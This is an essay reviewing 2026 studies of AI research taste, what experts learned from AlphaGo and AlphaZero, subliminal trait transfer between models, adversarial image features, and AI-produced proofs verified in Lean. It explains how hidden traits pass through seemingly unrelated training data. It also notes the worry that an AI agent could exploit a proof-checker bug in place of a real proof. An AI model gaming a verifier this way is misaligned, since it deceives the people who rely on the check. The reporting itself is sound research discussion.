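*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experts' views about which research is worth doing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, each in response to a question such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

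At first, the researchers' individual preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, for which they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference an estimated 77% of the time.

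The 77% estimate is imperfect because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, and about 70% on the 52 pairs left after removing four frequently repeated proposals. All these figures cover only cases in which at least one expert had a firm opinion, so they overstate how often experts agree about proposals in general.

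The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of 92 pairs. The lowest score was 41%, and the average was about 52%. The nine models released after Fable 5, in June and July 2026, scored between 46% and 59%. These results are close to guesswork. If 19 people tossed a coin for each pair, the best would typically also score about 60%, and their scores would vary about as much as the models' did. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. When it could see the questions that the proposals answered, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

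The 60% and 77% figures also come from different tasks, since the researchers gave their own opinions while the models predicted a particular researcher's opinion. Baig and colleagues also asked the models for their own judgments, which tests them as observers rather than as proxies for a researcher. Fable 5 again scored 60%, while Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. Opus 5's own judgments may therefore have been closer to the researchers' opinions than its predictions were, but with so few pairs the change could be chance.

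The researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for each group of 15. A commenter discussing *TASTE* on the online forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote relatively little reasoning and apparently could not search the web. The models also did not discuss the proposals with each other, although discussion had made the researchers' judgments more consistent.

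The benchmark cannot show a preference for model-written text, because Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair. Opus 4.6 scored only 45%, so having written the proposals did not help it predict what experts would think of them. In a separate comparison, researchers chose between model-written proposals and paraphrased human-written ones, and each kind won about half the time. But the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so this result is mostly noise.

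### Separating disagreement from error

Some disagreements can be identified as mistakes without waiting for a later outcome. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used Fable 5 to classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time or information could have resolved these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and future experiments might settle some of those. In a further 21%, the researchers weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and there may be no correct answer.

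Models also make mistakes that researchers can detect without knowing which proposal is better. The order of two proposals should not matter, but reversing it changed the probability that Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max gave to a proposal by 25 percentage points on average. Much of that change was simple inconsistency, since asking again in the same order changed the probability by 16 points. For Fable 5, both figures were about 4 points. Models that changed their answers more when the order was reversed tended to score lower.

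The models also sometimes failed to follow instructions. They were given the researchers' guidelines, which included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied mainly on how well they answered it. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs rose by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

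Other differences look more like differences in values. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. They correlated these scores with the researchers' preferences and with the models' predictions of those preferences. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Models' scores for | Correlation with researchers' preferences | Correlation with models' predictions |
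|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.07 to 0.23 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| Novelty | 0.36 to 0.51 | −0.22 to 0.12 |
| Feasibility | −0.41 to −0.29, and −0.42 for one model | −0.44 to −0.28 |

The models could apparently identify the novelty that researchers valued, but it had almost no effect on their predictions. These depended instead on the models' own judgments of importance, which the researchers mostly did not share. A model whose choices differ from people's may therefore still be useful for measuring one aspect of an artifact. In this case, asking the models which proposal was more novel might have predicted the researchers' preferences better than asking which one the researchers would prefer.

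### When later results can settle the question

Some studies compare judgments with later outcomes. In Sherburn (2026), the outcomes are experimental results. *TasteVal* gave models eight open-ended problems typical of leading AI research and had them design experiments, interpret the results, and decide what to try next. A separate AI agent wrote the code for every model so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computation on an H100, a chip widely used for AI.

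Sherburn measured how much computation a model needed to match a human expert's score. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% of the experts' computation to match their score. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The model's run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

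The best models' multiplier for computation saved has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But performance measured by final score doubled about every 14.6 months and did not accelerate.

These results are consistent with the poor scores on TASTE. Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and a way to measure success, so a model could do well by choosing experiments that no expert would have chosen. Baig and colleagues asked which problems and plans experts preferred, and an unusual choice counted against the model. TasteVal does not test the choice of question, and a model could be better than people at finding answers while still differing from them about which questions are interesting.

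Researchers have also used publication records, but these reflect what the research community did, which is not always what turned out best. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduced TastyBench, a test of whether models can predict which approaches will prove useful. It ranks papers by citation velocity, $V(t)=dC/dt$, where $C$ is the number of citations so far, estimated as the slope of a straight line fitted to a paper's citation counts over time. Because citations accumulate over time, they can reflect usefulness that researchers discover after publication, but fashionable topics also attract citations. A model that predicts citations well may have learned what researchers will notice, including their mistakes about what is useful.

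In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and propose new research in four fields. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the published work more closely on broad directions than on specific methods, and the models fell well short of the human communities in both the literature they cited and the ideas they proposed. The models would therefore have been poor guides to where researchers were going, but the proposals that didn't match published work were not necessarily bad, since nobody may have tried them.

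### An experiment with two observers

Hughes and colleagues' definition requires an observer who predicts later artifacts better after seeing more of the earlier ones. Ratings of interest, preferences between proposals and experimental success do not measure this. Ratings of single items can also miss repetition across a sequence. In *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025), people compared pairs of images, and their judgments showed no significant difference in originality between those based on GPT-4o's ideas and those based on art students' ideas, even though GPT-4o reused 59% of its concepts across runs.

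In TASTE, the models predict the researchers' scores. When Baig and colleagues gave them earlier judgments as examples, along with the guidelines, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. If the researchers' judgments were the sequence that the models observed, its history would have improved Kimi K3's predictions and worsened Opus 5's.

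In a direct test, people and a model would predict the same artifacts after seeing the same history. The artifacts should come from a system that researchers can run many times, such as a simulated world, and should be absent from the model's training data. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, each observer would receive four candidates for a later artifact $T$, one real and three false, and give each a probability. If the real one receives probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is 2 bits if the observer gives all four the same probability, and 1 bit if the observer gives the real one a probability of one half.

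The choice of false candidates determines what the loss measures. If they come from the same position in other runs, observers have to recognise the path this run is taking, whereas if they come from earlier or later in the same run, observers have to know how far the system will have developed by then. The researchers would need to choose the rule for selecting false candidates before seeing the results. Using only four candidates also limits how much novelty the test can detect, because an observer who has no idea can always give each one equal probability and lose 2 bits. With 64 candidates, this limit would be 6 bits, but people would find the task much more tiring.

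Each amount of history would need its own group of people, so testing four amounts with 50 people each would require 200 participants. Each group would predict several later artifacts without learning the answers, and the model would do the same in separate sessions. Another group could study artifacts from an unrelated system, to show how much of any improvement comes from practice with this kind of task. The results might look like this made-up example, with losses in bits.

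| Artifacts seen | People, T = 50 | Model, T = 50 | People, T = 100 | Model, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 80 | – | – | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The model and the human participants both find artifact 100 harder to predict than artifact 50 after the same amount of history, as novelty requires. More history improves both observers' predictions of artifact 50, but only the model's predictions of artifact 100. Because the model's loss falls with more history, artifact 100 cannot be pure noise, and people must be missing a pattern that the model can use. If neither observer improved, the experiment could not distinguish noise from a pattern too difficult for either. The researchers should also give some participants more time, since people may fail to improve because they were rushed.

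The studies of mathematical problems, research proposals and art did not include this experiment. ARC Prize came closer by having people and GPT-6 Astra learn the same unfamiliar games. It had expected models that could win to still need more actions than people, but found that once a leading model understood a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. R&D World reports that the model's best run took an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline.

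Counting moves does not separate understanding the rules from planning well. To test learnability, ARC Prize would also need players who start at a later level without seeing the earlier ones, so it could measure how much the earlier levels help. Snorkel AI measures this for models.

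## What people can learn from AI, and what only models can

Nobody seems to have tested learnability by filling in a loss table for human observers, but several studies have measured whether people got better at a task after seeing how an AI did it. Others have found that a model can learn structure from data in which people would probably see nothing useful.

### Go players after AlphaGo

The longest record comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed by the end of 2017. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after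 either move. The researchers scored the human move as

$$100\%-(\text{win rate after KataGo's move}-\text{win rate after the human move}).$$

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the score is 97%.

The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after the new programs appeared. Shin and colleagues allowed for differences between players, so the rise does not just reflect stronger players joining the profession.

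They also looked for the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game on record. This move should come later as the record grows, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. These departures also became better moves. Before the new programs, they scored 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves by similar players at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, the departures improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which reduced the gap to 0.09 points.

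Players could have achieved some of this by memorising moves from KataGo or similar programs. But only about 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although memorising would have helped little there because 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game in the record by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred moves. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, dated just before the new programs appeared, so that any sequence people had copied from those games would no longer count as new. This hardly changed the rise in novelty.

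The study therefore provides strong evidence against pure copying, but weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement, because it has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. It also uses KataGo to measure quality, so "better" means closer to what a program recommends, although this is a reasonable standard when the program beats everyone. The result fits Hughes and colleagues' expectation that an expert could learn from AlphaZero's successive policies, but it does not show that professionals can predict how the next, stronger program will play.

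### Concepts taught to chess grandmasters

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what they could learn from the programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead extracted lessons from AlphaZero's network and presented them to four of the world's best chess players.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another, who can then use it to solve a new problem. They assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes internally from a chess position. To find candidates, they collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. From such a position, AlphaZero's search explores many lines of play and settles on one. The researchers looked for a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries that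 separates the chosen line from the rejected ones:

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\geq v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{at every step }t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations along the chosen line and a rejected line. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many vectors, some of which applied only to a single position. A teachability filter then tested each candidate on another network:

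1. The researchers gathered positions that exemplify the concept and set some aside for a test.
2. As the student, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know the concept. They chose the latest version whose preferred move matched AlphaZero's less than 20% of the time.
3. They trained the student on the remaining positions to give each possible move the same probability as AlphaZero does. The training minimises $\sum_x \mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\pi_{\text{student}}(x)]$, where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.
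4. They counted how often the student and AlphaZero preferred the same move in the test positions.
5. They compared this result with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any good chess lesson might help a little.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The students learned the remaining ones quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of its original training.

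A second filter tested novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between top human players. They extracted basic patterns from each set, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from $k$ of them. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error than the human ones for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. The filter compares games rather than players' knowledge, so an idea that people know but rarely play could still pass.

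Each grandmaster then solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles in each test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. Without the first player, the totals are 13 of 40 and 19 of 40.

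Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no control group, so some of their improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle or from easier puzzles in the second test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles' difficulty may have varied. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

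It can be hard to tell what a player has learned from AlphaZero. In one example, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance near Black's king, then pulled the bishop back. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the provocation "clever" and explained how White could attack the advanced pawn. The grandmaster had missed all four earlier puzzles on the concept and now solved two of four new ones. But provoking a pawn like this is a familiar idea in chess. Schut and colleagues considered a different part of the line potentially new, a queen sacrifice several moves later that works only because the pawn has advanced. The grandmaster did not mention the sacrifice in the quoted comment. On another concept, giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed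 it on a new puzzle afterwards.

The filter uses a student network to predict what people can learn. The student has the same design as its teacher, AlphaZero, and comes from an earlier stage of the same training, so it may learn AlphaZero's concepts easily for reasons that don't apply to people. Schut and colleagues say that teaching a network may differ from teaching a human. Their results cannot show how well the filter predicts human learning, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed it. Researchers would also have to try to teach people some of the concepts that the student networks could not learn.

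### Traits that pass between related models

Some lessons do depend on how closely the teacher and student are related. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than a control student does, although neither saw a word about animals in training.

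The original result had an important condition. As Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recount, the preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not between different ones, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' theory explains this by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. In the simplest case, the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount $\delta$, and a matrix $J$ records how the outputs change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and

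$$\delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\delta)=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\geq 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the data are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different.

Later studies have confirmed the effect but found it uneven. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced it clearly in Qwen, more weakly in Gemma and hardly at all in Ministral. In the strongest case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

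Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. They found the strongest transfer when the added set was of intermediate size, and none when they retrained all the model's weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around a question. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no instruction. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

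#### Whether the models must be related

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by Camila Blank and colleagues, supports the original condition that the models must start out alike. It tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transfer between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a reason for this condition. A slight shift in the numbers can give the student the right bias only if the student's internal structure links the two in the same way as the teacher's.

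The largest comparison found that transfer is much stronger between closely related models but can also occur between unrelated ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting weights, training data, size and design of small language models. When teacher and student came from the same model in the Pythia family, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Contrary to Nief and colleagues, Tang and colleagues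 also found transfer when they retrained all of a model's weights.

A student model learned more easily from an unrelated teacher when it received the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With these probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But they include the probabilities for animal names, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. Excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

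#### What a person could find in the numbers

The evidence that people cannot read the signal is mostly indirect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The result may differ between models. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those rates. These lists kept 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. A person could also count the numbers and might notice that some were unusually common, but couldn't connect them to elephants without already knowing how that particular model's preferences affect its numbers.

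Suppose the later artifact in a loss table is the teacher's answer to a question about its favourite animal. As a related student trains on more lists, it assigns that answer a higher probability, so the loss decreases down the column. For a person reading the same lists, the loss probably stays flat.

Skills can also pass between models this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, filtering out anything about counting or spelling. A student model trained on the answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting. In a version with weaker transfer, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on answers from the ordinary model stayed at 26.6%.

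They also tested whether the student could learn a skill no model could have seen before, predicting the output of a small neural network with random weights. The student learned from unrelated text to account for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This worked only when the student saw the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words. When it saw only the text, it learned to answer in the right format but not to predict the numbers.

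### Image features that people overlook

An earlier line of research found patterns that even unrelated models can use. Researchers had known for years that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the classifier is responding to real patterns, which help it recognise ordinary images but which people do not see. Many researchers had previously treated the wrong answers as a malfunction.

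To test this, they built a training set that looked mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog slightly until a classifier labelled it a cat, then filed it under "cat". A person would still see a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new classifier scored 63.3% when the researchers had chosen the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when they had always replaced each class with the same other class. Guessing would score about 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% score is the more convincing evidence, because a classifier that relied on what people see in those training images would have learned the wrong class for each kind of object and done worse than guessing. With random labels, a little of the visible content may have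 become linked to the new labels and helped the classifier.

Other network designs could also learn from these images, so the useful patterns must come from the photographs and not from a particular network's starting weights. In the owl experiments, most of the signal came from the starting weights.

Later work suggests that these patterns are partly related to human vision. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them share underlying patterns with features that people recognise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that the alterations themselves can contain features people can identify.

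People can also respond to such alterations. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people saw images briefly and had to choose between two wrong classes. Alterations designed to fool networks biased people's choices towards the intended class, but the bias was significant only when they answered quickly. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to resist small alterations. At one strength, alterations that fooled these networks caused people to miss the original category about 90% of the time. Alterations of similar size designed with ordinary networks had very little effect on people. A model's training therefore affects how much of what it detects people can also see.

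### Detector designs that physicists explained afterwards

In physics, an AI can produce a design that works in simulation before anyone knows why. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better ways to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by comparing laser light that has travelled along two four-kilometre arms.

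The researchers described a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable settings. Some combinations of settings switch parts off, so the same grid can represent many detectors, including Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current design. Their search program, Urania, started from thousands of mostly random grids, adjusted the settings to make each simulated detector more sensitive, and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

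It found 50 designs that beat Voyager, even after the researchers tuned Voyager's settings for each purpose. (Their breakdown by purpose adds up to 59.) The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. These figures come from simulations, and the main comparison leaves out some sources of noise, so the results do not show that a real detector would perform as well.

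Krenn and colleagues studied several of the best designs and explained three in detail. They first made each component as transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if the detector stayed about as sensitive. They then removed spaces that did not matter, replaced parts of the grid that carried little signal with equivalent lasers, and swapped some pairs of mirrors for single mirrors. Once few parts remained, they could work out what each one did.

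Most of the designs Krenn and colleagues studied sent laser light into the arms from the side, which LIGO does not do. The supernova design used the pressure of light on ten-gram mirrors to amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists had already used this effect, called an optical spring, in LIGO's layout, and the team recognised the new version as a generalisation of it.

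The explanations also helped them find and fix faults. Short cavities in some simplified designs would have produced too much thermal noise, which the search had not taken into account. Longer cavities spread the light over a larger area of the mirrors and reduce this noise, so the researchers set a minimum length of five metres and optimised the designs again. In earlier trials that measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program had produced detectors that worked well only at those frequencies.

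Only three of the 50 designs have been explained in detail, but people may still be able to understand the other 47. Krenn and colleagues published all 50 so that other physicists could study them. The search ran automatically, but experts had to do the final work of simplifying and explaining each design. If a search can produce designs faster than people can explain them, the backlog of unexplained designs will grow even if every design is understandable.

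### Why some structure reaches people

The people who learned from AI in these studies were all experts. Experts can describe an artifact briefly using ideas they already have. A grandmaster can remember AlphaZero's plan as provoking a pawn and then attacking it, while a beginner might have to memorise the moves. Higher-rated grandmasters did not consistently improve more, but four players are too few to judge how much expertise matters. Expertise would help less with the lists of numbers, because the link between a number and an owl depends largely on one model's weights, not on a subject people study.

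Changing how a structure is presented can help people learn it more than expertise can. A person who asks the teacher model about its favourite animal will learn the answer at once, but could read 10,000 lists of numbers without finding it. Similarly, the random neural network has only 420 parameters, which would fit on a page. Someone with that page and a calculator could work out every output exactly, with a few hundred multiplications for each, and so do better than the student model. Showing that people cannot find a structure in the form a model learned from therefore does not show that the structure is beyond them.

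More time helps if people have something they can work on. The data on Go professionals cover about five years after AlphaGo, which gave them time to improve and to test their ideas against the programs. The grandmasters had a time limit, and Schut and colleagues suspect they would have learned more without it. Extra time with the lists of numbers would probably help little unless people also had access to the model. In the image experiments, people responded more like the networks when they had less time, so more time can also help people ignore what a model detects.

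Some structure may have no description short enough for a person to use. The image patterns might consist of thousands of faint relationships between pixels, which a computer could list but nobody could apply by eye. In other cases, people can get a short description by giving up some performance. Krenn and colleagues accepted half the sensitivity of the original neutron-star design to get one simple enough to explain. They understand the simpler detector, but their explanation doesn't fully cover why the original is twice as sensitive.

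## The 2026 mathematical proofs as a test of human legibility

Krenn and colleagues found faults in some of their detector designs only while figuring out how the designs worked, but a computer can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct before anybody understands it. In 2026 AI systems produced several major proofs, which people took anywhere from a day to many weeks to understand. This time between an artifact's appearance and people's understanding of it is the legibility lag. People's reactions to the proofs are some of the best evidence so far on how human legibility varies. Human legibility is how far people can check, follow, reuse and build on an artifact. For example, an engineer can reuse a theorem without following its proof, and a student can follow a proof without being able to build on it.

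### What a proof checker establishes

Most of these proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A theorem in Lean is a formula, and its proof is code that derives the formula from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this eases a "trust bottleneck", which exists because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on.

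The kernel cannot check whether the formula means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n+y^n=z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. If someone wrote this in Lean but forgot the word "positive", the kernel would accept $0^3+1^3=1^3$ as a disproof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes comparing the formal statement with the intended one as the crucial step that people must still do themselves.

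In November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem, or has somebody changed a definition? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The last question became more pressing in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding such bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls worries that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, although he had not seen one try this unasked. Lean's developers therefore recommend running several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug.

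None of the four questions is about why the theorem is true. A much smaller example shows the difference. Anyone with pencil and paper can confirm that

$$2^{67}-1=193{,}707{,}721\times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287.$$

The multiplication proves that the number on the left is not prime, but someone who checks it does not learn how to find the factors or whether $2^{71}-1$ is prime.

Until recently, few people had to accept a formal proof without an explanation, because formalising a proof took far longer than writing it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* quotes a 2005 rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as much effort, a 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours. OpenAI's models formalised a paper of that length in 17 hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first counts a person's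 working hours and the second is elapsed time for software. Still, a formal proof used to arrive years after the explanation, if at all, and can now arrive before it.

### Results that people digested quickly

The shortest lag belongs to a counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. One such map is

$$F(x,y)=(x+y^2,\;y).$$

The map $(x,y)\mapsto(x+y^2,\,y)$ has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere. This determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks area near each point. The map also has a polynomial inverse, $(u,v)\mapsto(u-v^2,\,v)$. According to the Jacobian conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

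On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. Work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable had led to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Lean and other independent checks appeared the same day. A person can also check such a counterexample with ordinary calculus, by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), published on his blog What's new on 21 July, the mathematician Terence Tao observed that the map was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Like the pattern in stage 9 of the constructed example, it is hard to find but easy to use.

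People also quickly absorbed two results in theoretical computer science. In the 3SUM problem, a program has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the obvious methods take about $n^3$ steps for $n$ points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent by itself would save only about 1% of the steps, so the result matters for theory but not for practical computing.

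An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams explained that the two authors then simplified and strengthened the proof, so at least two people understood it well enough to improve it before anybody else saw it. There was still a lag between the model producing the proof and people understanding it, but it came before publication, and its length isn't public.

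OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a program looks for true-or-false values of $n$ variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero, but the AI found one whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Writing a simpler proof is better evidence of understanding than saying that one followed the original, because the writer has to know which parts the argument needs.

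### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In three dimensions they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0,$$

where $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ any outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows what such a "blowup" looks like. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, its value at time $t$ is $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t=1$.

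On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the fluid equations can also blow up. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours and sent one another almost 5 million messages. Another model then formalised the proof in Lean. The agents relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combine infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into one that blows up. According to Quanta Magazine, the combined layers had previously needed a non-smooth outside force, which the prize problem does not allow. The AI found a way to keep the force smooth.

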